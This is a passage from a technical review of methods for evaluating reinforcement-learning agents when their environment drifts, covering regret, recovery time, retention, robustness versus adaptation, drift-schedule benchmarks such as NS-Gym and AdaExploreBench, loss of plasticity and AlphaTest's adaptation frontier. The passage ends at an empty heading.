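With H = 20, the drop is 3.45 for both the permanent crosser and the robot that later switches. The ideal comparator also drops, by 2.57, because no route is better than the road once the bridge weakens. Each robot could therefore have avoided only 0.88 of its drop. The road-taker doesn't drop, although it earns the least over the whole test.

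Dividing each robot's later reward by its own earlier reward makes this worse. The road-taker then scores 100%, the ideal comparator 70% and the permanent crosser 60%. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, instead use the same lower and upper bounds for every agent and every change. With bounds of 0 and 10, any robot scores 0.857 for using the bridge before the change, 0.512 for using it afterwards, and 0.6 for using the road at either time. They report the immediate damage separately and combine the other measures, including performance before and after the change and recovery time, into one adaptation score.

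Their experiments show how much an overall average can understate a drop in performance. Agents spent 400 episodes learning to reach a target on a 30 × 30 grid, and the researchers changed one part of the task after episode 250. In one condition, they shifted the agent's view by one cell in each direction. For DQN, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, this lowered the success rate over all 400 episodes from 0.687 to 0.479, a difference of 21 percentage points. The first 250 episodes were identical with and without the shift, so the whole difference came from the last 150, in which the success rate was about 55 points lower.

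Another condition cut the reward for reaching the target from 10 to 1. An agent that behaved exactly as before would have received a much lower return, and would have been judged a failure if the researchers had compared returns. They avoided this problem by using success rate.

Recovery time measures how long an agent takes to regain a stated level of performance after the change:

recovery time = smallest n for which the average reward over the w trips that start n trips after the change is at least the target

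Whether a robot counts as recovered depends on the target reward. If the target is the old average of 8.57, no robot can recover, because the best possible reward is now 6. If it is 80% of the ideal comparator's reward, or 4.8, the permanent crosser counts as recovered immediately without changing anything. A target of 90%, or 5.4, distinguishes the crosser from the ideal comparator, because the crosser's expected reward never reaches it.

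An agent can also meet the target by luck. With w = 10 and a target of 6, the permanent crosser has about a 41% chance of meeting the target on its first ten trips after the change. Testers can reduce this risk by requiring the agent to stay above the target for longer, or by averaging many runs before measuring. Heavy smoothing causes a different error. Wibowo and colleagues plot success as an average over the previous 50 episodes, so half the data for a point 25 episodes after the change still comes from before the change.

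An agent that recovers quickly can also have high regret. Suppose a robot tries the other route on every tenth trip to check on it, and switches its main route the moment θ drops. The checks add about 26 to its regret before the change and 9 afterwards. The total of 35 is about twice the regret of the robot that took 20 trips to switch.

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Drift*, express this trade-off in a formula for agents that explore by choosing actions partly at random. In a simplified model, the bound on dynamic regret grows at each step by

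C₁ × ξ / λ + C₂ × λ

Here λ controls how random the policy is, ξ measures how far the best solution has moved since the previous step, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Too little randomness slows the agent's response to a change, and too much loses reward when nothing is changing. The sum is smallest at λ = √(C₁ξ/C₂), so the best λ doubles when ξ quadruples. A recovery time reported without the reward lost to exploration covers only the first term.

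### When earlier conditions return

If the test switches back to the earlier conditions, as Run and Ding suggest, testers can also measure how much the agent has retained:

retention = performance under the old conditions after learning the new ones − performance under the old conditions before

Researchers in lifelong learning, where one agent learns a series of tasks, call similar measures "backward transfer" or "performance maintenance". According to *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2023), a value of zero means neither forgetting nor further learning, and a positive value means the agent is getting better at the old task. But *Lifelong Learning using Eigentasks* (2020) subtracts losses instead of rewards, so an improvement gives a negative value.

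A retention score of zero doesn't mean an agent performs well, because an agent that was poor at the start and stayed poor also scores zero. *L2Explorer* (2022), which presents a test environment for lifelong learning, therefore also compares the agent with an expert trained only on the task in question.

Suppose workers repair the bridge after trip 200, and θ returns to 0.95 for another 100 trips. A robot that stays on the road earns 600, while the ideal comparator earns 857. The robot may have forgotten how to use a strong bridge, or it may not know about the repair, because it can't learn anything about θ by taking the road. Testers can distinguish these explanations by announcing the repair. If the robot then crosses the bridge, it had kept the skill and lacked only the information.

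Testers can also compare the first recovery with later ones. If the bridge weakens every winter, a robot that remembers last winter might switch after 5 trips instead of 20. Testers should also measure old skills during a transition as well as at the end, because of what Meinert and colleagues call the stability gap, a sharp but temporary loss of earlier abilities. A robot that is safe again by spring may still have fallen many times before then.

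### Separating adaptation from robustness

Good performance after a change doesn't prove that the agent adapted. The road-taker earns the same as the ideal comparator in the second half because its fixed policy happens to suit a weak bridge. Such a policy is robust to the change. Testers can distinguish robustness from adaptation by running several versions of the same agent through the same change.

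To measure robustness alone, the testers make a frozen copy of the agent just before the change and stop it from learning. If the agent has a memory, they also stop updates to the copy's memory. On the bridge, a frozen copy of the switching robot keeps crossing and earns 512 after the change, while the original earns 582, so adaptation accounts for the difference of 70.

A frozen policy's robustness can vary greatly with the type of change. Wibowo and colleagues cite results for a simulated running robot whose policy, trained without noise, scored 5,751. Random noise in its observations cut the score to 901, while noise of the same numerical size in its actions cut it to 3,790. They point out that the two changes may not be equally severe, even though the noise is numerically the same size.

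Comparing a learner with a copy restarted at the change shows whether past experience helps or hurts. The robot that averages the rewards from all its crossings uses the bridge while that average is above 6. If it crossed on all of the first 100 trips, it would need about 292 more crossings before it switched, so in this test it behaves just like the permanent crosser. If the testers erase its record at trip 100, it switches after four or five crossings on average and earns about 596 in the second half instead of 512.

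In this case a comparator told of the change does the same thing, because the robot's best response to the news is to erase its record. The comparison shows that about 84 of the robot's regret of 88 comes from relying on old evidence, and about 4 from learning the new conditions once that evidence is gone. A team improving this robot should work on how it notices changes and discards data, since faster learning could reduce regret by at most about 4.

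Erasing everything harms some other agents. Meinert and colleagues describe tests by Wan and colleagues, who changed a reward in one part of an environment and left the rest the same. Agents that planned with learned models adapted poorly because their stored data still described the old reward. Clearing this data made the agents forget what they had learned about places they no longer visited. A comparator told of the change is therefore not always an upper limit on what an agent could achieve.

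For agents that learn through context, Run and Ding recommend running the agent with and without outdated evidence and keeping everything else the same:

sensitivity to outdated evidence = return with valid evidence − return with valid and outdated evidence

Suppose the averaging robot has recorded ten recent crossings at θ = 0.80, five of them safe. Its average for the bridge is 5, so it takes the road and earns 6. If the testers add 100 older crossings, 86 of them safe, the average rises to 8.27. The robot then takes the bridge, where its expected payoff is 5.12, which gives a sensitivity of 0.88 per trip. Run and Ding advise using old evidence with a high success rate, because weak evidence is easy to ignore. They also advise keeping the two records equal in length and format, because otherwise the comparison may measure the effect of a longer input.

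An agent can also pass this test without being able to judge which evidence still applies. Run and Ding warn that an agent may succeed on a changing task simply by favouring recent data. After a single permanent change, the newest data are also the valid data, so a robot that considers only its last few crossings looks as capable as one that worked out what had happened. They suggest including a baseline that sees only recent data, changing the order of the evidence, and bringing back earlier conditions. If the full agent does no better than this baseline when old conditions return, the testers have no evidence that its longer memory helps.

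High return combined with high sensitivity to outdated evidence suggests that an agent is capable but brittle. Low sensitivity combined with poor performance when old conditions come back suggests that the agent forgets too much.

### Repeating whole lifetimes

Episodes with resets give testers many independent samples of a fixed policy's return, as Bowling and Elelimy note. A learning robot's 200 trips are not independent. Even at θ = 0.95, the averaging robot has a 14% chance of falling on its first crossing. If it falls, its average is zero, so it takes the road on the remaining 199 trips and earns 1,194. A confidence interval calculated from those trips would be extremely narrow because nearly all the rewards are 6, even though they all result from one unlucky fall.

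The unit to repeat is therefore the whole lifetime. A lifetime with one change provides only one recovery time, however many trips it contains.

Testers can also rank two robots wrongly if they compare only one lifetime of each. Over 200 trips, the switching robot is expected to earn 70 more than the permanent crosser, but the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of about 74. The crosser would earn more in about 15% of such comparisons. If testers give both robots the same chance events, so that a given plank holds or breaks for both on the same trip, that figure falls to about 5%. With 20 such pairs of runs, the average difference has a standard error of about 10, which is small enough to tell the robots apart.

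Run and Ding ask researchers to report how results vary across random seeds, task orders and frequencies of change. Recovery times need particular care because some runs may end before the agent recovers. If an agent recovers after 10, 20 and 30 trips in three runs but doesn't recover in two others, the average of 20 trips covers only the three runs in which it recovered. Testers should also report that it failed to recover in two of the five runs.

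### Comparing agents that took different tests

Two agents can have similar failure rates when each is tested adaptively, even if one is much worse than the other. Suppose one robot always crosses, and another crosses only when θ is at least 0.82. The first chooses wrongly at every value below 0.843, and the second only between 0.82 and 0.843. A good adaptive method soon concentrates its tests on the values where each robot fails, so both might then fail 90% of their tests. If both are instead tested on the same 31 values from 0.70 to 1.00, the first chooses wrongly at 15 and the second at 3.

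Teams can use adaptive tests to find faults and a shared fixed set of tests to compare agents. For learning agents, the shared set should consist of whole drift schedules with the same starting experience, chance events and score limits. Statistical corrections can estimate an overall failure rate from unevenly chosen tests, but only if the team knows how the method chose them. If a team scores agents by "adaptation volume", the range of changes an agent can adapt to, it has to search the same set of possible changes for every agent.

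If crossing wears out the bridge, a robot that always crosses faces a weaker bridge than one that takes the road, even when both follow the same schedule. Total return over the whole lifetime still compares them fairly, because each robot's own choices determine how much its bridge wears.

### What existing benchmarks measure

Meinert and colleagues wrote what they call an opinionated list of ten desirable properties for agents that learn throughout one continuing lifetime, and checked a selection of existing benchmarks against most of these properties. They based their judgments on the experiments researchers had reported, rather than on what the same software could be made to do. They also set three conditions for testing such agents: the agent gets no labels or signals marking its tasks, no reset undoes the consequences of its actions, and it keeps learning during the test.

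Continual World, a series of robot manipulation tasks, and COOM, a series of tasks in a first-person video game, both signal each task change to the agent. CORA combines several collections of games and household tasks. EARL is the 2021 benchmark for agents that learn with little human help, and LoCA is the test with the local reward change. Jelly Bean World is an endless grid world. One experiment there reversed the agent's rewards at intervals without signaling the change.

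| Benchmark | No task labels or signals | No resets | Keeps learning | What the results measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual World, COOM | No | No | Yes | Forgetting and transfer |
| CORA | In some runs | No | Yes | Forgetting and transfer |
| EARL | Yes | Partly: resets are rare | Yes | Learning and recovery without help |
| LoCA | Yes, in standard runs | No | Yes | Revising one outdated prediction |
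| Jelly Bean World experiment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Adaptation to recurring rewards |

The benchmarks that measure forgetting most directly therefore keep the resets. The Jelly Bean World experiment meets all three conditions but doesn't measure retention separately. Similarly, in two simulated walking tasks, Lifelong Hopper and Lifelong Ant, the robot's physical state carries over when its target speed changes, but the reported results don't separate what the robot remembers from how quickly it adjusts.

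Meinert and colleagues also looked for evidence of six behaviours: keeping old abilities while learning new ones, long-term memory, learning things before any reward depends on them, predicting the consequences of actions, weighing competing outcomes, and coordinating several plans. None of the benchmarks they reviewed shows all six in one agent under the three conditions. Separate successes aren't enough, because an agent that remembers well when resets undo its mistakes may not do so when its mistakes last.

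They propose their own benchmark, a grid world in which the agent has to eat, drink and follow a moving light while the colours of its food vary from place to place. They designed it to meet all three conditions and to measure several of the six behaviours separately. They have not yet compared agents on it, and its basic version doesn't directly test whether an agent keeps revising its predictions as the world changes.

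## Test environments that change on a schedule

An agent's recovery time and dynamic regret depend heavily on the drift schedule that testers choose. One early method of generating schedules came from earthquake engineering, where engineers test a scale model of a building by shaking it on a table. Munoz and Baudry (2009), in *Artificial table testing dynamically adaptive systems*, applied the idea to software that reconfigures itself when conditions change.

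### The artificial shaking table

The test system was a web server. Three numbers described its environment: how many requests arrived per second, how many files people could request, and how widely the requests were spread across those files. The server came with written rules for adding and removing data servers and a cache, which keeps copies of popular files. For example, if many requests were for the same files and the server had no cache, it was supposed to add one.

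The right configuration could depend on earlier conditions as well as current ones, so Munoz and Baudry tested the server on sequences of conditions. They call a sequence an "artificial earthquake" if it contains both small and large steps and swings back and forth instead of moving steadily in one direction. On the bridge, the values 0.95, 0.94, 0.95, 0.80, 0.95 would be an artificial earthquake because they fall and rise by 0.01, then fall and rise by 0.15.

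A search program built each sequence by changing one condition at a time and looking for a high score:

score = 0.6 × sharp changes + 0.4 × coverage + 0 × realism

The first term counts places where the size of the steps changes abruptly. Coverage counts how many conditions the sequence includes from a checklist of combinations of the three numbers. Realism measures how closely the sequence resembles real traffic. Munoz and Baudry gave realism no weight because traffic differs so much between websites. As a result, some of their earthquakes may never occur in practice. The program used no information about how the server responded, so the earthquakes are drift schedules written in advance.

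To test the method, Munoz and Baudry planted 90 faults, each in a separate copy of the software that controlled the server's adaptation. They ran the original and all the copies through 300 earthquakes of 60 conditions each, and counted a fault as detected if its copy ever chose a different configuration from the original. The earthquakes exposed 96% of the faults. The researchers examined the remaining copies and judged that they behaved exactly like the original, so they reported a detection rate of 100%.

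Every earthquake exposed 56% of the faults, but whether others appeared depended on the size or order of the changes. Some faults involving confusion between "medium" and "high" values showed up only when conditions moved between those levels in small steps. A fault in the rules for removing data servers appeared only when the request rate went from low to high and back to low. Testing each rate separately would miss this fault, just as testing each bridge condition separately would miss a robot that leaves the bridge when it weakens but never returns after a repair.

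The experiment covered one server and one setting of the search, and the researchers chose the faults themselves. They didn't compare the earthquakes with random sequences, so the results don't show whether the sharp changes were necessary. They could also compare each copy with a correct original. Testers of a reinforcement learning agent rarely have one, so they must rely on a pass criterion or a score.

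### Building a schedule in NS-Gym

NS-Gym, the toolkit by Keplinger and colleagues, lets testers build a drift schedule from separate parts. It adds drift to existing simulated tasks from Gymnasium, a widely used software library. Testers choose a task and one or more parameters to vary, then attach two functions to each parameter:

- A scheduler determines when θ changes. At every step it returns yes or no. The built-in schedulers can return yes at every step, at regular intervals or at random.
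- An update function determines how θ changes. Whenever the scheduler returns yes, it calculates the new value, for example by adding a fixed amount or taking a random step. Testers can limit the total change or its speed.

In one example, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The pole's mass grows by 0.1 at every step, and gravity randomly increases or decreases every third step.

On the bridge, an abrupt drop needs a scheduler that returns yes only after trip 50, and a gradual decline needs one that returns yes after every trip. Because the scheduler and the update function are separate, testers can move the drop from trip 50 to trip 150 without changing anything else.

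The last setting is the notification level, which determines whether the agent learns that a parameter has changed, and by how much. It also determines which model NS-Gym gives to agents that plan by simulating the results of their actions. Agents that learn the size of the change get a model of the current environment, and the others get a model of the original one. Neither model includes future changes.

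### What the NS-Gym benchmark found

Keplinger and colleagues tested six algorithms on four tasks. The agents trained in unchanging versions of the tasks and then acted in changing ones. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses slippery ice and receives 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. In Bridge, a grid world introduced by Lecarpentier and Rachelson, it receives 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for falling into a hole. In CliffWalking, the agent loses 1 point per ordinary step and 100 per fall, and gains 100 at the goal. In CartPole, it receives 1 for each step it keeps the pole balanced, up to 2,500.

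In the first experiment, one parameter changed once, after the agent's first decision. In FrozenLake and Bridge, the probability of moving in the intended direction went from 0.7 to 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. In CliffWalking, it fell from 1 to 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and in CartPole, the pole's mass rose from 0.1 to 1.0 or 1.5. In the second experiment, the parameter changed repeatedly. For example, the probability in FrozenLake started at 1 and fell by 0.2 after each of the first three decisions, while the pole's mass in CartPole rose by 0.1 after every decision.

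The algorithms differ mainly in how they combine planning with what they learned in training. MCTS plans by simulating many possible futures. AlphaZero guides this planning with a neural network, and PA-MCTS blends the planning results with those of an old policy. RATS plans for the worst possible changes. ADA-MCTS learns the new conditions as it acts and takes few risks while learning. DDQN relies on a trained network and does no planning. The table gives some average rewards with and without notification.

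| Task and change | Algorithm | Without notification | With notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, 0.7 to 0.4 | RATS | −0.98 | 0.34 |
| FrozenLake, 0.7 to 0.6 | RATS | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| FrozenLake, 0.7 to 0.8 | DDQN | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| CliffWalking, 1 to 0.8 | DDQN | −287 | −21 |
| CartPole, mass 0.1 to 1.0 | AlphaZero | 441 | 231 |
| CartPole, mass 0.1 to 1.5 | AlphaZero | 273 | 902 |
| CartPole, continuous change | PA-MCTS, relying mostly on planning | 109 | 1,392 |
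| Bridge, continuous change | AlphaZero | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| FrozenLake, continuous change | RATS | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Keplinger and colleagues conclude that notification generally improves performance, but their figures don't support this for single changes. If the three settings of PA-MCTS count separately, the full results allow 75 comparisons. Agents with notification did better in 34, worse in 37 and the same in 4. Under continuous change, they did better in 14 of 27 comparisons, worse in 10 and the same in 3. Many of these differences are smaller than the reported margins of error, so the counts show only that there is no general benefit. The effect was sometimes large. For example, in CartPole under continuous change, both MCTS and the PA-MCTS setting in the table did far better with an up-to-date model.

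The DDQN results suggest one reason notification can do harm. DDQN can't plan with a new model, so in the notified version it got 0.4 seconds to collect data and retrain. Its score improved in CliffWalking but dropped from 0.91 to 0.53 in FrozenLake when the ice became less slippery. The old policy already worked well there, and the brief retraining may have damaged it.

Caution also helped in only some tasks. RATS scored 0.97 in FrozenLake when the probability rose to 0.8, the best result of any algorithm. When it wasn't notified of the change, it fell into a hole almost every time in Bridge when the probability dropped to 0.4.

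The size of a change also does not predict how hard it is. Keplinger and colleagues measure size by the largest difference in any transition probability, so the changes from 0.7 to 0.6 and from 0.7 to 0.8 both have size 0.1. But DDQN scored 0.66 after the first change, which makes the ice more slippery, and 0.91 after the second, which makes it less slippery.

The single-change experiment shows little about recovery, because the change comes after the first decision of each episode, so nearly the whole episode runs under the new conditions. A fixed test at the new value of θ would probably give similar scores. This is a weakness of the benchmark, not the toolkit, which lets testers put the change halfway through an episode. Keplinger and colleagues acknowledge that the toolkit offers a limited range of tasks.

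### Changes that the agent triggers

*AbideGym* (Aryan, Liu and Childress, 2025) makes the timing of a change depend on the agent's behaviour. In its task, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. If the agent stays still for more than a certain number of steps, the key stops working and a coloured tile appears elsewhere on the grid. Stepping on this tile then opens the door. If the agent stays still even longer, the grid grows (for example, from 4 × 4 to 6 × 6), new walls may appear, and the agent goes back to the start.

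These changes happen within an episode, so the agent has to abandon a plan it has already begun. They are also reproducible, since the same behaviour triggers the same change. However, an agent that has memorised the route to the key and follows it without stopping never triggers a change, so it can pass without adapting to anything. An agent that walks in circles also avoids the change, because each move resets the counter. Before comparing scores, testers therefore have to record which changes each agent triggered.

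AbideGym also includes a variable that shows whether the change is active. Testers who want to know whether an agent can detect the change by itself must hide this variable from it. Aryan and colleagues describe the software as an early implementation and leave the comparison of agents to future work, so there is no evidence yet about which faults it finds.

### A hidden rule change for language models

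*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents that learn through context. In each episode, the agent plays a role such as production planner. It receives a series of cases, each described by eight numbers, and chooses one of four actions, from doing nothing to a strong intervention. Only three of the numbers matter, and a higher value of each calls for either a stronger or a weaker action. The agent has to find out which numbers matter and in which direction.

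The hidden rule belongs to one of four families. It may add up the evidence from the three numbers, require all of them to meet a condition, require just one to do so, or check them in order of priority. The agent knows the four families but not which one applies.

An episode has 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, the agent can use up to 16 probes, in which it invents cases and sees how much each of the four actions would earn. After the batch, it sees what its choices earned. The program removes the cases and choices from the agent's record but keeps the probes. The agent can therefore notice that its earnings have fallen, but it has to probe to find out why.

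After batch 5, 6 or 7, the rule changes without warning. One of the three relevant numbers stops mattering, and a previously irrelevant number takes its place. One of the other two remains as important as before, but its effect reverses.

Wang and colleagues ran eight models on 256 episodes. Their main score, calibrated accuracy, gives partial credit for actions that are nearly as good as the best one:

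calibrated accuracy = (p − b) / (1 − b)

Here p is the agent's average result on a scale from 0 for the worst action to 1 for the best, and b is the expected result of choosing at random. If b is 0.4 and an agent gets 0.7, its score is 50%. A random agent has an expected score of 0%.

The researchers also ran seven of the models on a version in which the rule never changed, and the table includes those scores. The score in the last column combines how much of the change the model identified with how often the changes it reported were correct.

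| Model | Calibrated accuracy, rule changes | Calibrated accuracy, rule stays the same | Distinct probes per episode, rule changes | Recognition of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | not tested | 88 | 63.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 62.5% | 99 | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9% | 67.6% | 113 | 44.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 50.6% | 42 | 25.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 41.1% | 23 | 10.0% |
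| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6% | 22.8% | 13 | 10.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 12.4% | 8 | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 8.7% | 5 | 6.3% |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would have ranked above GPT-6 Sol in a test with an unchanging rule, but GPT-6 Sol scored 9 points higher once the rule changed. The two weakest models' scores barely fell after the change because they had learned so little beforehand.

The other six lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change. In the last two batches, all six were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level. The episode ends five to seven batches after the change, so the test can't show whether they would have recovered with more time.

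Wang and colleagues then varied the test to find out what limited the models' scores. When the rule never changed, the seven models scored 5.3 points higher on average. When the rule changed but the program kept all past cases in the record, they scored 10.3 points higher. (The paper's main text gives 6.2 and 9.4 points, averaged over six of the seven models.) Only Qwen3.8-27B scored lower with the full record. It also made 17 probes per episode instead of 42, and almost never repeated one after the change. Wang and colleagues suggest that it relied on outdated evidence.

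Forcing models to probe before every batch raised the average number of distinct probes from about 43 to 63 but didn't improve accuracy, which fell by a statistically insignificant 1.4 points on average. GPT-6 Sol's accuracy fell by 7.9 points. Wang and colleagues infer that the models choose uninformative probes, though they did not measure probe quality directly.

In one production-scheduling episode, GPT-6 Sol had a different problem, which was that it got useful evidence and didn't act on it. At first, falling output called for a stronger intervention, but after the change, rising output did. The model made two probes that differed only in whether output was falling or rising. Authorising overtime earned −0.08 when output was falling and 0.12 when it was rising, while a weaker action earned less when output was rising. These results contradicted the old rule, but at the end of the episode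 the model still reported that falling output called for a stronger intervention. In a case with steeply falling output, it chose the strongest action and earned −0.33, when reordering the work on the same production line would have earned 0.50.

Across all eight models, agents identified 33.5% of the replacements but only 10.8% of the reversals. In 36.3% of episodes, they described the rule exactly the same way before and after it changed.

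Every episode in the standard test has one change of the same type, near the middle. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real environments are more complicated, and they have not yet varied the size of the change or switched between rule families. The results are therefore good evidence that these models struggle with one kind of hidden change, but much weaker evidence about how they handle drift in general.

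### Losing the ability to learn

A schedule with one change can't show whether an agent gets worse at adapting over a long life. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) repeatedly cycled an agent through five Atari games, and it played each for 20 million frames before switching. The agent, Rainbow, combined earlier techniques that its developers had tuned to learn one game at a time. The researchers never reset its network or its stored experience.

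Rainbow did relatively well on its first visit to each game. On later visits to most games it learned more slowly and ended with lower scores, until in some cases it no longer improved at all. It had lost plasticity, the ability to learn. Forgetting alone doesn't explain the lower scores, because an agent that forgot a game completely but could still learn would reach its old score again.

Suppose θ for the bridge drops every winter and rises every spring. A forgetful robot might take 20 trips to switch to the road each winter. A robot that is losing plasticity might take 20 trips in the first winter, 40 in the second and 80 in the third. The two robots would look the same in a test that ended after one winter.

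Abbas and colleagues looked for the cause inside the network. In the game Alien, the network's weights changed less with each visit, although its prediction errors remained large, and fewer of its units were active. Units of this type contribute nothing to learning while their output is zero, so the network could change less as more of them became inactive. Replacing them with pairs of units that respond to opposite signals helped the agent keep learning.

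The comparison with an agent that starts afresh is idealised, because the researchers never ran such an agent and instead repeated Rainbow's first-visit results for every later visit. They averaged only five runs because the experiments took more than a month, and they describe the results as a demonstration that such failures can happen. The effect also depended on the type of change. When they switched between versions of the same game, they found clear loss of plasticity in Breakout but not in Freeway or Space Invaders. In Freeway, the agent recovered faster on later visits and exceeded its earlier scores.

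### Gradual drift and instability

Switching from one Atari game to another changes almost everything at once. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (Chua, Precup and Richards, 2026) studied gradual drift instead. In one environment, an agent moved through four rooms, and some of its actions failed at random, as if the floor were slippery. The probability of failure rose and fell in an irregular wave. In the other environment, simulated bodies learned to walk or run while their mass drifted in a similar way, changing every ten episodes. The paper also tested drift that didn't repeat.

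Chua and colleagues compared methods that restore plasticity, for example by resetting the last layers of the network, with methods that protect stability, the agent's ability to keep what it has learned. The stability methods, which slow changes to the network's parameters, performed better. Chua and colleagues conclude that under continuous change, performance declines mainly because new learning disrupts what the agent already knew, and that lack of plasticity matters less.

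Their own method combines stability with successor features, which split the value of an action into two parts:

value = ψ · w

Here ψ predicts which features of the environment the agent will meet if it takes the action, and w gives the reward for each. In a simplified version for the bridge, the features are a safe crossing, a fall and an arrival by road, so w is (10, 0, 6). For crossing at θ = 0.95, ψ is (0.857, 0.143, 0), which gives a value of 8.57, as before. When θ drifts, ψ has to change but w can stay the same.

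The agent keeps several copies of the parameters that produce ψ, and they change at different speeds. It learns with the fastest copy, which then moves part of the way back towards the next slower one:

new fast value = fast value + r × (slow value − fast value)

Suppose the fast copy's estimate of the chance of a safe crossing is 0.60 after a run of falls, while the slower copy's is still 0.80. If r is 0.1, the fast copy's estimate moves a tenth of the way toward the slower one, to 0.62. This reduces the effect of a few unlucky trips, but if the falls continue, the slower copy's estimate gradually drops too. Chua and colleagues found that this method worked better than protecting the value estimates directly, and that it worked best with copies that update at several speeds.

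The two studies are compatible because they differ in the agents, the tasks and the type of drift. Abrupt changes between very different games require the agent to learn a lot each time, so losing plasticity harms its performance. If θ drifts slowly and returns to earlier values, old knowledge remains useful and forgetting it does more harm. The evidence for instability is also indirect. Resetting part of a network restores its ability to learn but also erases knowledge, so a poor result after a reset doesn't prove that the agent had kept its plasticity.

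The schedule affects which weaknesses testers find. A team that tests only with abrupt changes may choose an agent that learns quickly but is unstable under slow drift. The team should test with the kind of drift it expects after release, and with enough changes to show whether the agent adapts more slowly as changes accumulate.

### What the author of a schedule controls

Because testers can repeat a schedule exactly, they can change one feature, such as the order of conditions, and isolate its effect. Suppose the averaging robot makes 50 trips at θ = 0.95 and 50 at 0.80. The two possible orders expose different faults. If the strong bridge comes first, the robot usually keeps crossing after the bridge weakens. If the weak bridge comes first, the robot usually switches to the road within a few trips and never finds out that the bridge has become stronger.

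Once a schedule is public, developers can train on it. AdaExploreBench comes with 1,000 training episodes made by the same process as the test. If those episodes follow the same timing as the test, a model could learn to start probing again around batch 6 whether or not it had noticed a change, like the robot programmed to switch at trip 51. Testers can keep the test schedules private, draw the time of the change from a much wider range, and include episodes where nothing changes. Those episodes would reveal a model that re-explores by habit, because it would start probing again even though its earnings hadn't dropped.

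A harder limitation is that a schedule contains only the changes its author thought of. Wang and colleagues asked three people to rate 40 of their episodes, and at least two of the three found the reversal plausible in 90% of them. This is evidence that the changes are realistic, but not that they include the ones an agent will meet after release. Random schedules have the same problem. NS-Gym can vary the slipperiness of a frozen lake, but it can't make the ice crack unless someone adds cracks to the simulator. A search over parameters can find harmful values that no one thought to schedule, but only for parameters the simulator includes.

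## Finding the limit of what an agent can adapt to

Testers who write a drift schedule have to guess which changes will be hard for an agent. *Testing the Plasticity of Reinforcement Learning Based Systems* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2022) introduced AlphaTest, a tool that instead searches for the adaptation frontier, the boundary between the changes an agent can adapt to and those it can't. AlphaTest changes the parameters of a simulated environment, lets the agent continue learning there, and then checks whether the agent performs well enough. Earlier tools searched for environments in which a trained agent fails, but they didn't let the agent keep learning.

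### Adaptation and regression

AlphaTest starts with an agent trained in the original environment, E₀. In each changed environment it trains this agent several times, for a limited period and with a different random seed each time. Testers supply two pass criteria. In Biagiola and Tonella's experiments, a run counted as adapted if the agent's average reward was no more than 20% below its average in E₀. They then put the adapted agents back into E₀ and counted a regression if the reward there was more than 5% below the original. The results give two probabilities:

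adaptation probability = runs that adapt / all runs

regression probability = adapted runs that regress / adapted runs

AlphaTest treats the agent as able to adapt if the adaptation probability is above 0.5, which with three runs means at least two must succeed. The regression probability, like the retention score, shows whether learning the new conditions made the agent forget the old ones.

A frontier pair consists of two environments that are close together, one in which the agent can adapt and one in which it can't. For environments p and q with n parameters,

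distance = (1/n) × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ| / ((|pᵢ| + |qᵢ|) / 2)

Each term is the difference between a parameter's two values divided by their average. On this measure, bridges with θ = 0.95 and θ = 0.80 are 0.17 apart.

### How the search works

Biagiola and Tonella explain the algorithm with invented results for CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. They vary the mass of the cart from 1.0 to 10.0 and the mass of the pole from 0.1 to 4.0. The lowest values are the original ones.

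1. AlphaTest doubles one parameter at a time until the agent fails, or halves it if smaller values are harder. The agent stays frozen in this step, because AlphaTest needs only a rough idea of where trouble starts. In the example, the agent fails at a cart mass of 2.0 and at a pole mass of 0.4, so the multipliers are 2 and 4.
2. Repeated multiplication gives cart masses of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 10 and pole masses of 0.1, 0.4, 1.6 and 4.0. Apart from the original, these make 19 combinations. AlphaTest picks from them, for example at random, and trains the agent in each until it finds one where the agent can't adapt.
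3. Starting from that failure and the original environment, AlphaTest repeatedly halves the gap in one parameter until it has a success and a failure that are close enough to form a frontier pair. It then returns to step 2 and continues until it has covered all the combinations.
4. AlphaTest divides the whole parameter range into a grid and enters the results. It fills each empty cell with the average of any neighbouring cells that already have a value, and repeats this until the grid is full.
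5. It counts the cells.

In the example, the agent adapts in all three runs at a cart mass of 4.0 and a pole mass of 1.6, but in none at 10.0 and 4.0. AlphaTest halves the gap in cart mass between the original environment and the failure, which gives 5.5. With the pole mass still at 4.0, the agent adapts in one run out of three, so this is also a failure. It is 1.64 away from the original environment, and the example requires a distance of at most 0.5. AlphaTest next halves the gap in pole mass, which gives 2.05. Here the agent adapts in two runs out of three, a success. The latest success and failure differ only in pole mass:

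distance = ½ × (0 + 1.95 / 3.025) = 0.32

They therefore form a frontier pair, and the halving stops.

AlphaTest saves time by skipping environments whose result it can infer. Since the agent adapted at 4.0 and 1.6 but failed at 5.5 and 4.0, AlphaTest assumes that the agent would also adapt with a lighter cart and pole than in the first case, and would also fail with a heavier cart than in the second.

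The final count gives two measures:

adaptation volume = cells with an adaptation probability above 0.5 / all cells

anti-regression volume = adapted cells with a regression probability of at most 0.5 / adapted cells

When two parameters vary, AlphaTest also draws maps of where the agent adapts and where it regresses. With more parameters, it groups similar frontier pairs and shows which parameter values distinguish the groups.

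### What the experiments found

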